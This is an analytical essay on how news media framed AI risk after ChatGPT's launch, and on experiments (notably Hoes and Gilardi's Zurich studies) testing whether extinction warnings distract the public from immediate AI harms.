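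The number of AI articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it. The share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Warning frames became three times as common relative to other frames. Frames in which something threatens harm became nearly twice as common, but those that name who or what is at risk grew by only 39%, so writers were often mentioning a danger without saying whom it threatened.

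Two annotators independently read 200 danger sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it to identify the dangers. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. The rest came largely from threats that the writer described very broadly or not at all. These vague threats made up 13% of the earlier sentences and 28% of the later ones according to one annotator, and 16% and 30.5% according to the other.

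A sentence such as "experts are worried about the risks of AI" could refer to extinction, scams or both. Researchers who count all such sentences as part of the existential-risk narrative will find that it grew enormously in early 2023, while those who exclude them will find much less growth, and neither group can prove the other wrong. Readers also have to guess which danger is meant, and they probably assume it is the one they last heard about. In the summer of 2023 that may often have been extinction. If so, even vague stories that never mentioned extinction would have helped to make "AI risk" mean extinction.

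The method may explain some of the vagueness. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed single sentences that mentioned AI, and a reporter may well have named the danger in the next sentence. Their collection also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement was published, so it includes coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's resignation but almost none of the coverage that the critics complained about that summer.

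Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied much the same period in Britain. They analysed themes in the headlines of 671 news items about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023, as Ryazanov and colleagues describe it. They found no strong sign of political polarisation, according to Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Headlines are worth studying separately because many people read nothing else. However, editors write headlines to attract attention, so they may exaggerate how much of the article is about danger.

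Alarming headlines about AI can also be about fears other than extinction. The Columbia Journalism Review's examples of alarmist headlines about chatbots included one about the "Godfather of AI" thinking AI could kill humans, but also ones about a Microsoft chatbot that said it wanted to be alive and a "scarily intelligent robot" that could do the reader's job. A count of alarming headlines like these would combine several fears.

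### The four narratives

A commentary in the journal Nature Human Behaviour offers a scheme that seems made for this question. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, distinguish four narratives:

- The existential risk narrative warns that the successors of today's systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
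- The effective accelerationist narrative favours rapid development and treats existential risk as zero or close to it.
- The immediate societal risks narrative is concerned only with present harms such as deepfake pornography and AI's effects on the environment.
- The balanced risks narrative takes both kinds of risk seriously and looks for connections between them.

Gilardi and colleagues did not count what share of the news each of the four narratives makes up, which would come close to settling how much of it is about extinction. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, accurately say that the commentary examined the volume and sentiment of AI news and "proposed" the four narratives. The available figure measures tone. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from the university where one of the commentary's authors works, reports that 46% of articles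 about generative AI are negative. A negative article might be about extinction, but it might equally be about deepfakes or a chatbot that invents court cases.

Sorting real articles into the four narratives would also be hard. Gilardi and colleagues include the distraction hypothesis in the immediate risks narrative, so Wong's article in The Atlantic would belong there. But much of that article is about the extinction statement, and a program that counted words would probably put it under existential risk. Such a program would find more extinction coverage as the critics got more of their objections into the news.

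Anthis and colleagues analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, interviewed AI professionals, and identified three main debates, including whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People who agree in that debate may still disagree about distraction, because people may want to slow AI down to save their jobs as well as to save humanity.

### A job-loss story with an extinction warning

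Suppose a bank replaces 2,000 call-centre workers with a chatbot. A reporter interviews two of the workers, a union official and an economist, and ends the article with a well-known scientist who says the same technology could lead to human extinction. A researcher who searches for the word "extinction" will count this as an extinction story, while one who sorts stories by their main topic will count it as a job-loss story.

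Extinction's measured share of the coverage can depend heavily on whether articles that mention it only in passing are counted. Suppose that, out of 100 articles about AI harms, five are mainly about extinction and 20 others briefly quote a warning about it. Extinction's share is 25% if every article that mentions it counts, but 5% if only the articles mainly about it do.

The 27-country study would count the bank story twice, under societal harm and under existential risk. The same three researchers also studied six countries over the same period, using a classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that has no separate category for existential risk. The scientist's warning would fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 14.4% (Australia) to 21.4% (Israel) of articles. A reader who mistook those figures for coverage of existential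 risk would think it two or three times as common as in the 27-country study.

That category also covers software that doesn't work and decisions that nobody can explain. Allaham and colleagues found articles in it about ChatGPT's crude safeguards in left-wing American outlets and about AI annihilating humankind in right-wing ones. The category for discrimination is also mixed. It appeared in 36.1% of the articles from right-wing American outlets, more than in any other group of outlets, partly because those outlets accused AI companies of bias against conservatives. A high count for discrimination therefore doesn't always mean that the news is covering the harms Buolamwini campaigns about.

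In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule, counting a risk only if it was part of a piece's core argument. By that rule, the bank story would be about short-term risk alone. They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three people sorted these, putting 31 under short-term risk, 11 under long-term risk and 32 under no risk.

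Long-term risk made up about a quarter of the pieces that dealt with risk, far more than 7.2%. The two figures measure different things, because the Swedish category includes any hypothetical scenario as well as existential threats. Opinion writers are also freer to speculate than reporters. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, and two of the best-known people in the Swedish debate, Max Tegmark and Olle Häggström, are academics worried about where AI is heading. Tegmark initiated the pause letter. Even so, Bruinsma and colleagues found that the emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards, whereas the distraction hypothesis would predict a decline.

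The way articles are classified can also hide coverage of extinction risk. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and selected those that contained both a term for AI and a word such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Some of them are not about AI risk, because the danger they describe has another source.

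Shen then ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and matched its topics to the seven main categories of the MIT classification. Three of the seven, including discrimination and system safety, got a weight of exactly zero. Yet the collection included the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The model had only 18 topics, and articles about extinction presumably share most of their vocabulary with articles about AI policy or AI companies.

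The misinformation category had the opposite problem. Its peaks came mostly from news about AI laws, executive orders and technology firms' voluntary safety commitments. The bank story would probably count towards the socioeconomic harm category, and the scientist's warning would not appear in any category. Shen wanted to explain share prices and had no need to separate out news about extinction. But anyone who took the category names literally would conclude that the Journal ignored both bias and AI safety for ten years.

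### Front pages, broadcast time and shares

An article count gives a report at the top of a website the same weight as one that hardly anybody opened. Extinction might account for 7% of articles but 20% of front-page stories, or only 2% of them. The difference matters because front-page space is limited. Television time is also limited, and minutes are a better measure of it than items. A ten-minute interview with Hinton and a 20-second report about a scam each count as one item, but the interview takes up 30 times as much airtime.

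Shares and page views reflect what the public sees more closely than article counts do. If people share warnings about the end of the world more readily than reports about biased hiring software, extinction will make up a larger share of what they read than of what is published. The opposite is also possible, since a story about a celebrity deepfake may be shared more widely than one about an open letter on extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing popular sites, but they did not weight the articles by readership. Forbes and The Times of India published far more about AI than most of the other sites, so they had more influence on the results.

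The researchers in the 27-country study also could not download about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls or registration requirements. The study may therefore underrepresent newspapers that many officials read. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) partly fills this gap with a content analysis of three leading American dailies. It found a cautious tone and more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

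*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) also suggests that AI coverage is gloomy for reasons other than extinction. The study used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles more often carried a moral about caution, and the words that set them apart included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which fit present harms better than extinction. About 33% of the North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of a sample of other articles from the same outlets.

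*A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the chatbot's launch. The prominent themes were education, professional work, governance and social inclusion.

Shen's collection covers the most recent news of all these, and it ends in December 2025. A figure such as 7.2% therefore describes the news before the second wave of warnings in September 2026, and the share may have changed considerably since.

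## The Zurich experiments on 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, provide the best direct evidence of how news about extinction affects readers' other worries, which counts of news stories cannot measure. They published three survey experiments in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025. They found that headlines about an AI catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make them take immediate harms less seriously. One result did point towards distraction, and the conclusion drawn from the experiments depends heavily on how one interprets it.

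### How the experiments worked

The studies took place in February, May and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could join more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. They also preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. This makes it hard for researchers to find a pattern in their results and then claim they had expected it.

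Each group except the control group read five headlines with their opening text, about either catastrophe, immediate harms or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in subject. Otherwise, a difference in the answers might have come from one outlet being shriller or more left-wing than another. But five sober headlines may distract people less than one lurid one, and Meredith Whittaker was objecting to the manner as well as the subject when she complained of an "adrenalizing ghost story".

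Participants then rated statements about things AI might do. In Study 1 they judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing the described issue". Hoes and Gilardi call this rating capability. They later realised that the question might conflate an outcome's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three ratings. Participants in the first two studies rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated every statement.

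Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together. Answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks formed separate clusters, so participants were evidently not just expressing a general liking or dislike of AI.

### What the headlines changed

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed answers relevant to the distraction hypothesis. Each change is a regression coefficient, here the average difference in scale points between people who read those headlines and the control group. For example, a change of +0.28 would result if 28 in every 100 people answered one point higher and the rest answered the same.

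| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
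| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 18 hypotheses for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. With 69 tests in all, three or four would probably have come out significant by chance even if the headlines had changed nobody's mind.

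Adjusted P values account for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. In a study with 24 hypotheses, it would turn a P value of 0.45 into 1. Hoes and Gilardi give 0.67, so they must have used a less strict method, which the main text of their article does not name. The figures would fit the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests and then divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. For example, if 0.45 were the 16th smallest of 24, it would become 0.675. This method keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results low, though a few may remain.

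As Hoes and Gilardi intended, the headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing existential harm, but the effect was small. On the five-point scale, ratings rose by 6% or 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, they rose by only about 3% of the range, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, as expected if there is spillover. In Study 1, people who had just read about catastrophe thought AI was more capable of causing harms such as bias and misinformation, and this result remained statistically significant after adjustment. It gives no sign that concerns compete. But it came from the question that Hoes and Gilardi later distrusted, and the effect was weaker when they repeated the question in Study 3. The experiments therefore offer some evidence of spillover but do not establish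 it.

### The result that looks like distraction

In Study 2, participants who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. They also rated those harms as more likely. If both differences are real, the headlines made people expect more harm from AI in the next ten years but consider it less serious.

Participants who had just read about human extinction may have used the rating scale differently. They might give mass job loss a 7 instead of an 8 because a 10 now means something worse, even though they care just as much about people who lose their jobs. A critic of extinction talk could fairly answer that this shift is itself a form of distraction, because a minister who starts comparing biased hiring software with extinction will find it easier to postpone dealing with the software until next year.

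The adjusted P value for the fall is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That small difference is a poor reason to conclude that there was no effect. Adjustment reduces the risk of reporting effects that don't exist, but this paper reports the absence of an effect. A stricter adjustment makes evidence of distraction easier to dismiss, so it is not the cautious choice here. Hoes and Gilardi had also preregistered the distraction hypothesis in every study, so they didn't find the fall by searching the data for unusual results.

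A better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3, which asked the same question on the same scale with more participants, found a rise of 0.11 in the impact rating. Yet the two results are 0.53 points apart, and a rough calculation from the published P values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred times. Some other difference between the studies may explain it. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so an effect limited to Britain would not have appeared in Study 3. Each participant in Study 2 also rated a single immediate harm, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated the whole list. The catastrophe headlines might lower the perceived importance of one harm, such as bias, but not of another, such as job loss. The main text of the article does not break the results down by country or by type of harm.

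Weighting the two studies equally gives an average fall of about 0.15 points, with a 95% interval of at most −0.36 to +0.05 on the same rough calculation. The interval includes zero, but most of it is below zero, which would mean distraction. Averaging two results that disagree this much is crude, and Study 3 probably deserves more weight because its participants rated more statements. Still, the case against distraction looks weaker when Study 2 is given some weight.

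### How much distraction Study 3 leaves possible

Study 3 estimated the effect of the catastrophe headlines on the perceived impact of immediate harms at +0.11 (P = 0.45). This estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the headlines may still have had an effect. A 95% interval is more useful than the P value because it gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Hoes and Gilardi do not report one for this estimate, but readers can calculate an approximate interval from the published figures.

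The first step is to find the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. In a large sample, a P value of 0.45 corresponds to an estimate 0.755 standard errors away from zero. So:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

These numbers are reconstructed from rounded figures, so the last digit may be slightly off. The interval for the headlines' effect on the perceived impact of immediate harms runs from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40. A fall of 0.18 is what would happen if 18 people in every 100 lowered their rating by one point. Study 3 is therefore strong evidence against a fall as large as the 0.42 points in Study 2, at least among Americans who answer this kind of survey. The result is consistent with either a small fall from distraction or a rather larger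 rise from spillover.

The P value alone would have been weak evidence against distraction, because a study with this standard error would miss a true fall of 0.2 points nearly three times out of four. Study 3 is informative because its estimate was positive, which shifts the whole interval upwards. The same calculation gives a range of −0.18 to +0.32 for the likelihood of immediate harms and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale.

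A difference of 0.18 points, or 2% of the length of the scale, would hardly matter as the lasting effect of a decade of news. It might matter more as the effect of five headlines, because those headlines had not changed people's views of existential risk much either. If worry were a fixed quantity, and everything catastrophe gained came out of immediate harms, the rise of 0.31 in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm should go with a fall of about 0.31 for immediate harms. The interval for AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms excludes a fall that large, but not one about a third of the size. This suggests that full displacement did not happen and that partial displacement might have, though the test is rough because a belief about what AI can do is not the same as worry.

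### Ratings and priorities

Participants did not have to put one harm ahead of another in any of the three ratings, so the ratings do not establish Hoes and Gilardi's claim that immediate harms remained "top priorities" for people who had read about catastrophe. A participant might normally rate biased software 8 out of 10 and extinction 5, then rate them 8 and 9 after reading the headlines. The experiment would record no distraction because her rating of biased software had not changed, but if she could write only one letter to her representative, it might now be about extinction.

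In Study 3, people in every group rated existential harm lower than immediate harms for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. But the gap narrowed by 0.13 on the five-point scale and by 0.17 on the ten-point scale. In Study 1, the capability rating rose by 0.28 for existential harm and by 0.18 for immediate harms, so the gap narrowed by 0.10. Hoes and Gilardi do not test whether these changes in the gap are larger than chance would produce. If they are real, ratings of immediate harms rose, but by less than ratings of existential harm.

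The low ratings for existential harm are partly a result of the questions. Likelihood referred to the next ten years, so a person who was sure that AI would destroy humanity in 2050 should have given it the lowest score. Immediate harms, by definition, are already happening or about to. More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of extinction about the same as that of misinformation or job loss. They may have meant it, but on a scale that stops at 10, someone who gave job loss a 9 can't show that they think extinction would be a thousand times worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had a similar problem, because its experts rated the severity of 24 risks on one five-level scale. The study warns that such a scale is unavoidably imprecise to some degree, and that its levels may be easier to picture for a security breach than for a gradual change in society.

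A rating question also undoes part of the distraction that the critics were worried about, because asking people about biased algorithms reminds them of biased algorithms. McCombs and Shaw asked voters what the government should concentrate on and let them choose the subjects. If Hoes and Gilardi had asked an open question, such as "What worries you about AI?", they would have measured salience. The catastrophe group might then have written only about extinction, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it would have.

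Hoes and Gilardi did collect some answers that come closer to a choice when they had participants rank AI outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, also by likelihood. But they judged the distraction hypothesis by the three ratings, and the article's main text gives no results for the rankings. They also didn't repeat the rankings in Study 3, the largest study, which they designed to check the other two.

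They also asked participants how important other issues in society were. That question bears on the prediction by Richards and colleagues that subjects such as climate change and migration would lose attention too. News about an AI catastrophe could affect those subjects differently from other AI harms, because it reminds readers that AI exists, and so perhaps of deepfakes, but gives them no reason to think about migration. Zhu's clearest cases of competition were between the budget deficit and a war, which also have little in common. Here too, the paper lists the question but does not give the answers in its main text.

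The same goes for a petition for responsible AI development, which participants could support and sign. Signing a petition takes more effort than ticking a box, so it is better evidence of what people would do. But it would not have forced participants to choose between risks, because a person can sign the same petition out of fear of extinction or dislike of biased software. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, which is different from claiming that they distract people from other harms.

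### Five headlines in one sitting

Participants answered shortly after reading five headlines. The experiments therefore overstate the effect of the news if it wears off in a day, but understate it if it builds up over months of similar headlines, as in the summer of 2023.

Study 1 took place eight months after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement in 2023, so most participants, including those in the control group, must have already come across the idea. Political scientists call this pretreatment. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the warnings. If those warnings had distracted the public in 2023, the catastrophe group and the control group would both have been distracted before the study began, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

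Another difficulty is that the control group read no headlines at all. A newspaper that decides against an article on extinction prints something else, which may be an article on wage theft. If it runs the extinction article instead, readers miss what the other article would have taught them about wage theft, and they cannot be expected to worry about a problem they were never told about. To estimate that loss, a researcher would compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the effects they discuss in their paper are those of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. Their experiments test whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about other harms, but not whether coverage of catastrophe reduces coverage of those harms.

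Paid participants also read what the researchers gave them, whereas people outside a survey choose what to read. Someone tired of news about extinction risk can skip the article, and someone fascinated by it can read ten more and never reach the one about insurance algorithms. Random assignment deliberately removes these choices, so the experiments leave out one way distraction could happen.

### How people have read the result

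The article's title says that existential risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text, where they say that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction and that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that people do "not automatically" lose sight of today's problems when the discussion turns to distant ones. That wording fits the results well, since they count against the idea that any mention of extinction must make people care less about bias, but don't rule out that it sometimes does.

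Gilardi said in the same release that participants were "much more worried" about present risks, which is more than their answers showed. People can worry a great deal about an outcome they think is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Someone who accepts that figure and is certain that fraudsters already use deepfakes should rate fraud as far more likely, but might still worry more about extinction.

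We would expect no large fall if worries about AI are complements, meaning that each one strengthens the others. A family that learns its new boiler could explode does not usually become more relaxed about carbon monoxide, because it now distrusts the boiler. On this view, people who hear that AI might escape human control learn that its makers do not fully understand it, which is also a reason to doubt its judgement of job applicants. The positive estimates for capability fit this account, and Study 1 supports it.

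Even if concerns about extinction and immediate harms complement each other in people's minds, they can still compete elsewhere, for example for a charity's fixed budget. A weak argument can also damage a strong one in a public dispute, because an opponent who hears several warnings about AI can attack the least plausible and ignore the rest. Talk of extinction might then harm the campaign against biased software by making all critics of AI look like cranks. The experiments test this only partly. Participants who found the catastrophe headlines ridiculous could have rated immediate harms lower too, and on average they did not do so consistently, but no opponent was there to suggest it.

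Arvind Narayanan, who had complained in 2023 that the hype in the pause letter made real harms harder to tackle, praised the article when it came out and said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, before seeing the experiments. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from distraction among the groups that try to influence policy. He thought the second kind had not happened either, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had benefited campaigners on both sides despite their reluctance to work together. The Zurich data neither support nor contradict this political judgement.

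Other researchers think the institutional question is still open. Freire and colleagues, for example, discuss the Zurich result alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents the distraction argument as one about finite talent, funding and attention. Of these, only attention has much to do with survey answers. A doctoral student who decides to work on controlling superhuman machines will not spend those years on wrongful arrests, even if she is still just as angry about them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a lasting split between AI safety researchers, who mostly try to anticipate the dangers of more capable systems,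 and AI ethics researchers, who mostly study injustice and harm that have already occurred. They argue that this split increasingly shapes which risks governments, companies and researchers prioritize and which they sideline. If so, much of the distraction could take place among specialists, and a sample of the general public will include very few of them.

Six months before the experiments appeared, Gilardi and colleagues had already noted in their commentary on the four narratives that stories about AI can influence research priorities and policy agendas as well as public concern.

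Public opinion may in turn affect institutions. Swoboda and colleagues argue that playing up extinction would be a risky way for AI companies to escape regulation, because it would probably make voters and politicians more worried about AI in general and lead to more rules, including rules about current products. Study 1 gives some support to the first step, that talk of extinction makes people more worried about AI in general. Study 2 included questions on whether participants favoured policies to govern AI, which would have tested the next step, but Hoes and Gilardi left those answers out of their assessment of distraction.

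The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Swoboda and colleagues summarise, expects the opposite. He thinks companies talk about existential risk to present themselves as careful about safety, which takes the pressure off them to deal with the harms they are causing now. A reader who believed the companies could still think biased software is common and serious but trust its maker to fix it, so her ratings of capability, likelihood and impact would stay the same.

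## Which warnings raise concern and which lead people to act

People can believe a warning about extinction and still not act on it. The Zurich experiments measured beliefs about AI's dangers, but critics such as Buolamwini cared about where money and legislation go, which depends partly on which warnings get people to sign petitions and contact politicians. Much of the research on this comes from campaigners choosing which message to use. It suggests that extinction warnings change opinions fairly easily but are less effective than most other warnings about AI at getting people to act.

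### Fear, hope and support for regulation

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested three ways of telling 1,200 Americans about existential risk from AI. One article appealed to fear, one to hope and one to both. All three made people rate the risk higher than a control group did, and the appeal to fear had the largest effect. All three also raised support for regulating AI. The appeal to hope raised it most, because it gave people more confidence that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both fear and hope made people more willing to read about the risks and discuss them.

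Fear of AI and support for regulating it are therefore partly separate reactions. Roniger also found that Republicans saw more risk than others but were less supportive of regulation. The 22-word extinction statement of 2023 named a danger and no remedy, so a news report that only repeated it would probably have affected readers more like the fearful article than the hopeful one. Roniger measured people's views only after they had read the articles, and thought the study's limitations made it hard to base firm recommendations on it alone.

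*Effective AI Outreach* reports more dramatic figures from a pilot experiment in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation, though only 21% were "much more" concerned and 32% "much more" supportive. These changes are self-reported, and polite participants tend to say that a warning they have just read had some effect. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read catastrophe headlines with people who had not, and found that the headlines moved the relevant rating by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

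A study of Americans and Dutch people, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, found widespread support for government involvement among those who had become more aware of the risk. Warnings may not have caused that support, since people who already trust experts and governments may be quicker both to accept a warning and to back regulation. The study also found that people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, which is relevant because newspapers and broadcasters carried the 2023 warnings.

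Warnings about everyday harms raise support for regulation too. In May 2024, researchers had one group of Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits. Another group read a matching article on AI's risks in the same areas, such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. The article on risks suggested, for example, that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows how far each group's average answers differed from the control group's.

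| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

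The article on risks changed people's view of AI's effects nearly four times as much as it changed their view of regulation. It also made them trust science slightly less.

The way the researchers excluded hasty readers may have exaggerated these effects. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If the three groups started out the same size, the rule removed many hasty respondents from the two article groups but none from the control group, so the groups were no longer alike.

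The length of a warning probably matters as well. In an earlier experiment, the negative message was a single sentence warning that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and might end humanity. Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read nothing. Many people see little more than a sentence of a news story about extinction.

### Whether stricter rules would also help with present harms

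Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of extinction might also lead to rules on current AI products, and so help the causes that critics say it hurts. Concern about extinction would then spill over into remedies for other harms, such as fraud, even if nobody became more worried about those harms.

Some rules would address both current harms and catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety testing before release, independent audits, developer liability, transparency and whistleblower protection. They argue that politicians might introduce these after a teenager's suicide and later use them against catastrophic risks. Conversely, a law that lets families sue developers helps the parents of a child whom a chatbot has encouraged to harm himself, even if legislators wrote it with catastrophic risks in mind.

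But the overlap is limited. Fear most increased support for a pause on training new models, which would not help a man whom existing software has wrongly matched to a suspect. Testing helps only with the dangers that testers look for, and a laboratory that checks whether a model can help build a weapon may never check whether it rejects women's job applications. Managers who use software to cheat workers of wages may already be breaking labour law, in which case the workers need inspectors to enforce it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own plan, since anger about chatbots and children might lead only to age limits.

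The surveys do not show how far people want the same regulation to cover both extinction risk and other AI harms. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI might want a ban on superintelligence, labels on deepfakes, or both. To find out, a researcher could give half the participants an article about extinction and then ask everyone about particular measures, such as compulsory bias checks on hiring software. If those who read the article supported the checks more than those who didn't, that would be the kind of spillover that matters to the critics.

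### Making people choose between warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which makes people choose between messages instead of letting them call everything important, as rating questions do. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative.

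Each respondent answered 15 such questions, with four messages per question, and so saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. Each theme had only three messages, so every question included at least two themes.

The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (B − W) / N

B and W are the numbers of times people chose the message as the best and the worst of the four, and N is the number of times they saw it. Suppose people see a message 3,500 times, choosing it as the best 700 times and as the worst 1,050 times. Its score is (700 − 1,050) / 3,500, or −0.10. If everyone chose at random, each message would be chosen as best and as worst a quarter of the time each, and would score about zero.

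Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk scored lowest. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so almost any wording worked. Wording mattered much more for mental health, where one message in the voice of a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality lowered the score for the whole theme. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero.

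The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the results. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That theme overlaps with existential risk, because an AI-assisted biological weapon might cause extinction, so people may be put off more by an unfamiliar cause than by the scale of a catastrophe.

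MaxDiff works well for comparing messages but poorly for judging whether any of them is effective. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores have to balance out, and some theme must come last even if all six would persuade many people to sign. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a message puts people off. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody actually signed anything or contacted anyone.

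Trippenbach and colleagues filled one gap left by the Zurich ratings by making Americans choose between harms, and immediate ones such as job loss easily beat extinction. However, everyone saw messages on all the themes, so the test can't show whether reading about extinction made anyone less ready to act on jobs. A researcher could test that by having half the sample read an article about extinction before the MaxDiff questions. If the score for jobs were lower in that half, the article would have drawn attention away from jobs.

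### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why the public does not respond to warnings of extinction. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death tend to cling to what they already believe, and so push the warning away. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI seem far-fetched. The third is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

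Fear of death is the least convincing of these explanations. The children theme did very well, and people in focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Parents find these stories about death close to unbearable. Roniger's frightening article made people more willing to read and talk about extinction, which is not how people behave when they are avoiding a subject.

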